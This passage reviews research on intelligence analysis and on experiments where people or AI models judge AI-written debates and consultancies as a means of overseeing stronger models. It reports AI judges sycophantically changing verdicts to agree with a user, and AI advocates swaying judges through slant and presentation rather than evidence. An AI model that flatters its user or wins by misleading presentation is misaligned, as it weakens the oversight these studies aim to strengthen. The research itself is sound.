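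Analysts also gave little weight to the lack of evidence for weapons programmes, because Iraq had hidden such programmes before. This was partly reasonable, just as an advocate's failure to present evidence means little if they probably couldn't have found it. If a country has an 80% chance of hiding a programme, an analyst who starts at even odds and finds no sign of one should still think there is a 44% chance that it exists. But the Senate committee found that analysts went further, treating ambiguous evidence as proof of weapons and playing down evidence against them. It also found that the agencies had not used their own procedures for challenging assumptions, such as devil's advocates.

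Hindsight makes the dissenters look wiser than they may have looked at the time. The State Department's bureau was right about the nuclear programme, but one success doesn't show how much weight its dissents usually deserve. To judge that, researchers would need every estimate with a dissent, including those in which the majority was right. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues make a related point in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004). People often blame intelligence failures on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but they may be choosing the failures that fit this explanation.

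### The analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known method for preventing such mistakes is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed. American law has required agencies to use structured techniques of this kind since 2004. The version that Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* has eight steps:

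1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Working across each row, rate how consistent the item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove the items that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the most likely.
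6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Identify future events to watch for.

Working across the rows makes the analyst compare every item with every hypothesis, rather than seek support for a favourite. Ignoring the positive ratings has a similar purpose, because evidence that fits one hypothesis may fit the others just as well.

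In an invented example, a country moves tanks to its border. It may be planning an invasion, holding an exercise or bluffing to win concessions. The percentages show how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis.

| Evidence | Invasion | Exercise | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks are at the border | 2 (90%) | 2 (90%) | 2 (90%) |
| Field hospitals have fresh blood | 2 (80%) | −2 (2%) | −1 (10%) |
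| Reservists are still at home | −1 (30%) | 1 (60%) | 1 (60%) |
| Officers' families are still nearby | −1 (30%) | 1 (60%) | 1 (60%) |
| **ACH score** | **−2** | **−2** | **−1** |
| **Probability, starting from equal odds** | **63%** | **6%** | **31%** |

An analyst using ACH would pick the bluff, although an invasion is twice as likely. The tanks don't help distinguish the hypotheses, since they would be there in every case. Fresh blood is eight times as likely before an invasion as during a bluff. The reservists and the families are each half as likely before an invasion, so together they divide the odds by four, leaving them at 2 to 1 for an invasion. This calculation assumes that the items are independent.

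Simply counting the items against each hypothesis does worse. Two count against an invasion and one against each of the others, so an exercise, the least likely hypothesis, ties with a bluff for first place. Including the positive ratings doesn't help either. If the tanks are left out, the totals are 0 for an invasion, 0 for an exercise and 1 for a bluff. The ratings are too coarse to show that the blood should outweigh the other two items combined.

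The result also depends on how readily the analyst uses the lowest rating. An analyst with the same beliefs who rated the blood −2 for a bluff would get a three-way tie. Mandel and colleagues also object that ACH has no step for considering how likely each hypothesis was at the start. If bluffs were four times as common as invasions, the odds in the example would be 2 to 1 in favour of a bluff.

### Controlled tests

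In one of the first experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), Cheikes and colleagues asked 24 people, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, to judge three explanations for the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds, and half of the participants used ACH. The study appeared in a journal in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author.

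People gave more weight to evidence for whichever explanation they already favoured, though they seldom mistook evidence against it for evidence in its favour. Cheikes and colleagues measured this bias by the correlation between people's confidence in an explanation and their ratings of the next round's evidence for it. Among people with no experience as analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and 0.19 with it. Among those with experience, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

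The evidence of a benefit for inexperienced people comes from comparing seven people with five. The experiment also couldn't measure accuracy, because nobody has established what caused the explosion.

Mandel and colleagues used a problem with a calculable answer. They gave 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, a description of a captured man and asked which of four tribes he belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each. If the characteristics were independent, the correct probabilities were 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%. Twenty-five of the analysts, chosen at random, learned and used the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) then examined the same analysts' written work.

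| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between ratings of each clue's usefulness and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The difference in error could be due to chance, so the experiment gives no good evidence that ACH made the analysts less accurate overall. But ACH seems to have led them to neglect the tribes' sizes. As the last row shows, analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which clues mattered, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate. Both groups did worse than an analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25%, which would have produced an average error of 13.5 points.

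Other experiments found similar results. Karvetski and Mandel report that Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor order effects. In Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin's *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (2020), people acting as analysts gave less consistent probabilities after using ACH than before, and were no more accurate than a comparison group.

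### Training and realism

Supporters of ACH can object that these experiments didn't test the method properly. The British analysts had only half a day's training, and just 5 of the 25 followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. Most added up the evidence for and against each tribe, which Dhami and colleagues consider a better strategy because it uses more of the information. The results are therefore better evidence of how ACH performs after ordinary training than of how well experts could use it.

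A second objection is that real intelligence, unlike the evidence in the tribe problem, doesn't come as exact percentages from a man who has taken a truth serum. Mandel and colleagues reply that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. Karvetski and Mandel tested this with 227 Canadian graduates, who judged whether graffiti was the work of gang members or street artists. The evidence used words such as "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. People who used ACH were no more consistent in their judgments than those who didn't. The experiment didn't measure accuracy, since the cases had no correct answers.

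The reply is weaker for the first step of ACH, listing the hypotheses, because the researchers supplied the hypotheses in the experiments on the battleship, the tribes and the graffiti. In 2002 few analysts seriously considered that Iraq had destroyed its weapons but didn't want its enemies to be sure of it. A method that made them write down this possibility might have helped even if its scoring was poor. Researchers could test this by leaving the correct explanation off the list and seeing whether ACH helps people think of it.

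Heuer also argued that ACH helps colleagues see exactly where they disagree. Dhami and colleagues found little evidence for this, and confirmation bias persisted in one study of groups that all used a shared version of ACH. A matrix would at least have let readers of the Iraq estimate see which agencies rated the tubes differently.

### Combining several analysts' probabilities

Mandel and colleagues got much larger improvements from simple arithmetic. They first corrected each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, and subtracting 5 points from each brings the total to 100%. This correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, a total improvement of 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts.

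Some of this improvement required no insight from the analysts. The correct probabilities were fairly close to 25%, and averaging pulls even random answers towards that figure. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount. But the analysts' combined error of 9 points was clearly lower than the 13.5 points they would have got by giving every tribe 25%. Averaging also steadily improved their ranking of the four tribes, which it didn't do for random answers.

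Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) may reduce the benefit of averaging. In Karvetski and colleagues' experiment, the average of people's judgments was more accurate before they used ACH than after, and the gap grew with the number of judgments averaged.

Agencies can also check real forecasts against outcomes and adjust them accordingly. Mandel and colleagues cite a study in which analysts' forecasts were too cautious, and making them more extreme removed much of the error. They also cite a comparison in which a secret prediction market, where analysts could see their combined forecast, was more accurate than conventional analysis of the same questions. Mandel (2019) later urged some scepticism about whether the market was more accurate and, if so, whether combining opinions was the reason.

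As with juries and committees, averaging estimates can't correct a mistake that the analysts share, such as believing Curveball's reports. It can also leave a few specialists with little influence. If two centrifuge experts think there is a 20% chance that some tubes are for centrifuges, and eight other analysts think there is an 80% chance, the average is 68% unless somebody knows to give the experts more weight on that question.

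## Experiments in which people judge arguments written by AI

Researchers can have an AI system argue either side of a question as often as they like, so hundreds of people can judge cases that differ only in who argued which side, or how. This is close to rerunning the Team B debates with different advocates, which no agency can do.

### From short debates to longer ones

In the first attempts, people wrote the arguments. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave readers hard questions about long texts, with brief arguments for opposite answers. According to Carro and colleagues, these debates of one or two turns didn't make the readers more accurate.

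Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023. Their advocates could read the whole text, while the judges saw only the passages the advocates quoted. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human advocates with AI models. The questions were about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words, which the judges couldn't read. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, in no more than 900 words total. They could quote the story, and a program marked every quotation that matched the text exactly. The judges knew to trust only marked quotations, so an advocate could choose which passages to quote or misinterpret them but couldn't invent them. Many of the economic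 models also assume that advocates can't invent evidence.

| What the judge had | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 60% | 48% |
| A consultant, wrong half the time | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

In earlier work, people who could read the full text scored 89% on the hard questions, so debate brought judges close to that level. Debate also reduced people's errors by almost half compared with a consultant.

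Khan and colleagues then made the advocates more persuasive, for instance by having a model write up to 16 drafts of each argument and a second model pick the one most likely to win. They tested the effect on AI judges. As both debaters became more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. This fits the best-of-n model, which predicts that accuracy rises when both sides search harder. When consultants became more persuasive, the judges became less accurate.

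### Why equal debaters say little about unequal ones

Khan and colleagues measured accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model, so whatever strengthened one side strengthened the other too. They also rated the debaters with the Elo system used in chess, in which the chance that the first player beats the second is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

E₁ and E₂ are the two debaters' ratings. Each debater gets one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing wrong ones. In an invented example, a weak debater is rated 100 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and a strong debater is rated 400 and 200.

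| Debater with the correct answer | Debater with the wrong answer | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 64% |
| Strong | Strong | 76% |
| Strong | Weak | 91% |
| Weak | Strong | 36% |

Strengthening both debaters raises accuracy from 64% to 76%, an improvement like the one Khan and colleagues found. Strengthening only the debater with the wrong answer cuts accuracy to 36%. If the strong debater is assigned to a side at random, the judge is right 63% of the time, no more often than with two weak debaters, and persuadability is 0.27. An experimenter who tested only evenly matched debaters would see accuracy improve and miss the drop to 36%.

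The other experiments with human judges described below also don't use advocates whose strengths were measured and found to be unequal. Liu and colleagues come closest, by changing how one side presents its case.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Many disputes concern things that judges think they already know and may have strong feelings about, unlike a story they haven't read. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Accepting the consensus wasn't enough to answer these questions, and the two groups started out almost equally accurate.

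Copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued about each claim for three rounds and cited sources. Judges could question either side. In the consultancies, a single copy, the consultant, argued for or against the claim and was right about half the time. Each procedure produced 448 judgments. The table splits the consultancies by whether the consultant was right.

| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
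|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Consultancy, consultant right | 62% | 84% |
| Consultancy, consultant wrong | 61% | 37% |
| Consultancy overall | 61% | 60% |

People gave considerable weight to what the consultant said, and about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate improved accuracy by 7 percentage points both among people with mainstream beliefs and among sceptics. They emphasise that debate beat consultancy by 15 points in the mainstream group and by only 5 among sceptics, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups responded differently to consultants. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% among people with mainstream beliefs and rose from 59% to 64% among sceptics. When people had the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, only 40% of those with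 mainstream beliefs kept the right answer, compared with 61% of sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official sources also distrust a confident chatbot, though the experiment didn't test this.

Debate also gave judges a better idea of how likely they were to be right. Researchers measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always states 50% confidence scores 0.25, so if the judges' ratings meant probabilities, they would have done better after consultancies by always stating 50%.

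The 896 judgments came from 68 people, most of whom judged several claims, so a few unusual people could have affected the averages more than if each judgment had come from a different person.

### An adviser who is usually right

Experiments are efficient when the AI consultant is wrong half the time, but few people would keep using a chatbot that was wrong that often. A consultant that is usually right is harder to supervise, because people who trust it blindly do well until it makes a mistake.

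Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from an early version of GPT-4, and knew that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of useful things to look up, written by the same model.

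The model was right on 75% of the questions, which is the accuracy a person would get by accepting every answer unread. After weeks of paid research, the freelancers were right on 74% without the list and 73% with it.

The list may have failed partly because it wasn't very good. Experts reviewed the 12 questions the model had answered incorrectly and judged that only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert find its mistake.

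Doing research also made the freelancers more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which is a fair label if confidence rose more than the search results justified. Suppose a search finds contrary evidence in 40% of the cases where the model is wrong and 5% of the cases where it is right. Someone who starts out 75% confident in an answer should become 83% confident after finding nothing, but only 27% confident after finding a contradiction. A person can therefore reasonably become more confident in a wrong answer after a fruitless search. But across all the wrong answers, average confidence should fall to about 60%, whereas the freelancers' average confidence rose.

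The freelancers may have at first trusted the model less than its track record justified. Correcting this would have raised their confidence in every answer, right or wrong, which could explain part of this rise. Their research also helped somewhat, since their confidence rose less when the model was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to an AI model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had asked the model fewer questions, and those who asked none did best. These results cast doubt on whether the experiment shows, as it seemed to, that people can spot a model's mistakes by questioning it.

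People could have beaten the model without assessing its arguments. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, 75% of which are right. They will be right 82.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone and 65% for the person alone, guessing when they don't know. This strategy stops catching mistakes once the model correctly answers every question the person can. The short conversations don't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more errors.

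A smaller experiment by Recchia and colleagues was closer to a debate. Of 192 people who could chat with an AI model before answering, half also saw one argument for each possible answer. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. As in Parrish's experiments, one argument per side didn't clearly help, although people who saw both arguments did about as well as the model.

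### Unfamiliar science and a panel of judges

Carro and colleagues used longer debates and gave each judge only one question, so that what people learned from one debate couldn't affect how they judged another. One of their little-known topics was supersonic flight. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never flew will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, argued about the specific claim in three turns each of up to 100 words.

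| Group | Before | After the arguments | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% | – |
| Debate | 41% | 58% | – |
| Debate, then a new question on the same topic | 51% | 58% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52% | 63% | 62% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50% | 54% | 57% |

The main result, the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% in the second row, probably exaggerates the benefit. The percentages imply that this group had only 92 people. It happened to start well below 50%, so it had more wrong answers to correct than the other groups. All four groups that read debates improved, from about 49% to 58% on average. A gain of about 10 points, based on more than 400 people, is therefore a better estimate than 16.

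The comparison with consultancy is less certain. Only about 80 people had a consultant, so the 9-point gap between them and the main debate group could easily be due to chance. The gap is more convincing because Khan et al. and Rahman et al. found gaps of similar size with other questions and models.

In the experiment in the third row, people read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. They did as well as people who judged the debated claim itself, so debate may correct a person's general picture of a subject, though their score wasn't clearly better than guessing.

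Carro and colleagues also combined the answers that people gave after reading a debate, to calculate how accurate panels of judges would have been. A majority vote was right in 62.5% of cases. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. With this weighting, one judge who chooses A with a confidence of 90 outvotes two who choose B with confidences of 40 and 30.

When Carro and colleagues weighted the panels' votes by confidence, the final score improved, but by only two decisions if there were 72 panels, which would fit the percentages. The weighted panels also started out slightly more accurate, at 46% rather than 43%. There is better evidence that more confident people were more often right. Among all the people who had read a debate on their own question, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Raising the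 threshold to 85 left only 28% of the judgments and barely improved their accuracy.

Discussing the debate after reading it did not improve people's accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63% to 62%. They had all just read the same arguments, so they probably had little new to tell one another.

### The same debates before AI judges

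Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models less capable than the debater. The table shows the results for judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | 72% | 47% |

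Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were clearly larger than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after consultancy too, from 84% to 77%. The two other small open models also became less accurate after debate, though not by a clear margin.

AI judges were far more accurate than people before they read anything, presumably because their training data included the facts. Debate could then give them little new information and could still mislead them. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, where the AI judges had no prior information about what happened in the stories, debate raised their accuracy by 28 points. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and helps less when it has to overturn a belief. They also suspect it works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but can still follow them.

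To imitate people with strong opinions, Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. When given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. They also told the judges to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so the results partly reflect how each model reconciled two conflicting instructions. People who sincerely hold a false belief may behave differently.

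In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates when they role-played particular people, with their backgrounds and beliefs, compared with 69.8% when they didn't. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time. Some of the models may have been trained on the COVID-19 research, so these results don't establish that the models would judge better than people on a question new to both.

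Panels of AI judges did little to correct individual judges' mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three, as one would expect if the members made the same mistakes. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to discuss the question and agree on an answer reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority changed their answers in 54% of these discussions, compared with 5% for judges in the majority.

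When three copies of the model held a discussion and could still disagree at the end, minority judges with a true general belief gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while those with a false belief adopted it 18% of the time. This result fits poorly with the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although the judges were defending opinions they had received as instructions.

Panels of seven judges drawn from different models, each playing a different person, improved from 58% to 64% accuracy through discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 51% to 48%. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the roles together, so either could have caused the improvement.

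### Changing the presentation but not the evidence

In all of these debates, both advocates were free to argue as well as they could. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when only one side's presentation changes. They chose four detective stories and, in each, paired the culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty. Both AI advocates could use the whole story but couldn't add facts.

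Each story had one plain debate and 16 slanted ones, eight favouring each side. The opening statements and the other side's speeches stayed the same.

The slant moved decisions 8.6 percentage points towards its side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so the real effect could be small or as large as some differences between lawyers. The four kinds of slant were early framing, faulty reasoning, jargon and length. Their estimated effects ranged from 7 to 11 points, but too few people saw each kind to show that any single one had an effect, or that one worked better than another.

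People who noticed the slant seemed to resist it. About 30% of those who read a slanted debate correctly identified the slanted side, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other readers. However, Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after people had given their verdicts, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected its case.

The same problem affects another promising result. Among people who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Physical evidence may be a better guide than motive or opportunity, at least in detective stories. But people who had already spotted the culprit's mistake would naturally mention it, so telling others to look at physical evidence might not help them find it.

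Speaking order seemed to matter more than slant. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won more often even when accusing the wrong suspect, 59% of the time. This is the opposite of the recency effect in the laboratory experiments on individuals, where the last speaker usually had the advantage.

The order effect is less certain than it looks, because Liu and colleagues never reversed the order within a story. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. If the two stories in which it spoke first happened to be easier, which could easily happen with only four stories, people would have been more accurate in them whoever spoke first. The slant result doesn't have this weakness, since both sides of every story received each kind of slant.

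Overall, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. The debates may still have helped, because the judges might have been right much less than half the time without them. Liu and colleagues picked the most suspicious innocent person in each story and didn't ask what people would have decided without a debate.

### How debate can help while presentation still sways judges

These results are compatible. Suppose people are right 50% of the time unaided and 60% after a debate in which both sides are equally well presented, roughly what Carro and colleagues found. Suppose also that better presentation moves decisions by 9 percentage points, roughly the effect in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The last row instead uses a shift of 24 points, the effect of arranging one side's evidence as a story in the Johnson murder trial.

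| Effect of better presentation | Accuracy when the right side has it | Accuracy when the wrong side has it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 9 points | 69% | 51% | 60% |
| 24 points | 84% | 36% | 60% |

All three debates improve accuracy by 10 points on average. If presentation shifts the result by 9 points, a person facing a better-presented wrong case does about as well as a coin toss, and if it shifts the result by 24 points, they would be better off without the debate. The figures come from different tasks, so this calculation is only illustrative. The outcome depends on whether the truth's advantage in a debate is larger than the advantage of better presentation.

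An average also doesn't show which side's argument was presented better. If two copies of the same model learn the same tricks, much of the effect should cancel out, as it does when both sides search equally hard for arguments. But when a company and a customer each bring an AI advocate to a dispute, one advocate may be more persuasive than the other, so the effect may not cancel out.

Debate seems to help mainly by giving judges facts they can rely on. The largest gains came when judges knew nothing about the story and could see which quotations were real. Gains were smaller when people already had views and the advocates could cite or assert things judges couldn't easily check. In Liu and colleagues' debates, the slant changed how people interpreted the evidence but left the evidence itself unchanged. Even when verified quotations prevent advocates from inventing evidence, a skilled advocate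 can still make a weak inference sound strong.

### Paid online judges

The people in these experiments mostly read a short debate and gave an answer. Liu and colleagues paid participants $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. They excluded 31 of the 400 for failing a check on the story or reading implausibly fast. Rahman and colleagues' judges spent an average of 11 minutes on each claim. Someone whose career or another person's freedom depended on the verdict would probably take longer, reread the arguments and ask for documents.

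More careful judges may well do better. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations, without looking at how often they were right. These judges had the highest scores of any human judges in these experiments, though they also had the easiest facts to check. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, two of the researchers judged 36 debates between people and got every one right. They knew the task unusually well, so an organisation could not expect the same from its staff. They thought that more care would have prevented many of the other judges' errors in debates, but not in consultancies.

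The freelancers in a study by Recchia and colleagues had completed a trial version of the task, worked on it over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each question. Despite this effort, they did no better than the model they were checking, because they lacked the legal or medical knowledge to recognise a mistake. Court judges, who are trained and face high stakes, have missed flaws in scientific evidence for similar reasons.

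Paid online judges closely resemble the paid raters whose preferences AI companies partly use to train models. Both work quickly on subjects they may not know well. A shift of 8.6 points is large enough for a model to learn from if it is rewarded whenever such a rater picks its answer. The figure is only a rough guide to how much the judgments of a court or an expert committee would shift.

The questions were also simpler than most real disputes. Each had two possible answers, one certainly right, and an advocate could cover the main points in a few hundred words. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and did not have experts check them. None of these experiments gave people both opposing advocates and time set aside for independent research, although a committee could easily arrange both.

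## Experiments in which AI judges hear unequal AI advocates

An AI judge can start each trial with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can give it the same case many times, change only who argues which side, and measure how much a stronger advocate helps a side. People remember a case they have already heard, so researchers need new people for every combination of advocates they want to test.

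### Twenty-four thousand trials

Suttle and Lillis, who devised the persuadability score, used 15 appeals on which the court's judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Their advocates were four AI models: GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. Each model wrote 300 arguments of up to 300 words, covering both sides of every case. For each trial, they drew a case at random and one argument for each side, always from different advocates. They showed each trial to 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with more or less time to reason, and collected 24,000 decisions.

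The stronger advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 71% of trials, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90%.

Luck partly explains the lowest of these figures. A typical pair met about 100 times before each judge under each set of instructions, and with so few meetings, luck alone can give one advocate about 54% of the wins. The higher figures are far beyond what luck could produce. But all the trials reuse the same 15 cases, so they measure the effect in those cases much more precisely than in appeals generally. The cases were also close by design, so the effect is probably larger than in ordinary appeals.

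### Judges that only look independent

Guessing can lower a judge's persuadability score as much as independent thought can, so Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests. They replayed the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties in reverse order. They also asked each judge to decide cases without arguments, then again after reading one argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result.

| AI judge | Stronger advocate wins, average of all pairs | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pair | Verdict changes when the order is reversed | Verdict changes after one opposing argument |
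|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek, without reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano was easy to persuade, but two opposing arguments roughly cancelled out because it couldn't tell which was better. It therefore appears, in the first two columns, to resist skilled advocates best. A single opposing argument changed 82% of its verdicts, and reversing the order changed 58%, compared with the 50% expected if verdicts were random. The first three models had similar average scores but mostly kept their verdicts in these other tests, which suggests they formed their own views.

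Rahman and colleagues found a similar difference when AI judges heard a single adviser. GPT-4o did better with a strong adviser than with a weak one, while both advisers swayed a small Qwen model equally.

Some verdicts would change even if the order stayed the same, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. With no arguments to read, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time. Two identical trials would therefore disagree in at most 6% of cases, so most of its 18% change rate is probably a real order effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, so identical trials would disagree in 8% to 15% of cases, and its 11% change rate may be only random variation. For the steadiest judges, Suttle and Lillis attribute more of the changes to order than this comparison supports. Three of the 20 judges consistently favoured the first party, and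 five consistently favoured the second.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 55% of trials when the opposing argument came as a reply to that verdict, compared with 11% otherwise. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which models acquire when companies train them to be helpful. Adding a second advocate largely removes this problem because the judge no longer has a single user to agree with.

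### What made the stronger advocates win

A stronger advocate might win by raising better legal points or by expressing the same points more convincingly. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments in half of the trials. If weak advocates lose because they miss good points, the summary should help them catch up. The stronger advocates' lead shrank slightly with 14 of the 20 judges, but no single judge's change was clearly larger than chance would produce.

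They also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself, giving only one side the summary. The side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, by margins of 51% to 68% of trials. The four judges apparently heard the same arguments, so these results are weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be. The summary seemed to help GPT-4o more, which would make sense if the weaker advocate had missed more points. But most of GPT-5.1's lead over GPT-4o remained when both had the summary, so that part of the lead must have come from how they chose, developed or worded their points.

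The advocate who raised more points tended to win with some judges and lose with others. That advocate won 59% of trials judged by one small Qwen model but only 43% of those judged by one version of Gemini 3 Pro. The Qwen model's verdicts resembled those of a person who adds up arguments, while Gemini's resembled those of a person who averages them or holds each to a demanding standard. However, Claude usually raised the most points, so something else about Claude's arguments may have led Gemini to rule against them.

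Arguments based mainly on the law's wording also did better than those based on its purpose. But advocates may appeal to purpose when the wording favours the other side, so this doesn't show that such appeals are a mistake.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a court judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. The AI judges may have been responding to something the graduates didn't value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their ratings are weak evidence of what experts generally think.

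### Arguing for an answer the model would not give

The advocates in these trials had to argue the side they were given. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model argues better for the answer it would choose itself. They asked four models questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They kept the 145 questions for which rewording didn't change any model's answer, then had the models debate one another before a less capable AI judge.

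All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own answer. Carro and colleagues say this supports the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. When both sides spoke at the same time, it chose its usual answer to a question in about 85% of debates, regardless of who was arguing. Suppose the judge and a debater agree on 80% of questions, and the judge always follows its own opinion. The debater will win 80% of the time when arguing for its own answer and 20% when arguing against it, even though no argument has changed a decision.

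Another AI model compared individual arguments and rated those that debaters wrote against their own answers as clearer and more relevant. Better-rated arguments can therefore win less often, so a researcher who wants to know which advocate is stronger should count wins as well as rate speeches.

### When a critic knows more than the judge

Advocates can also be stronger than the judge, as they will be when people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this situation using programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. One AI model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether the solution was right and explained why. A weaker model then judged the solution.

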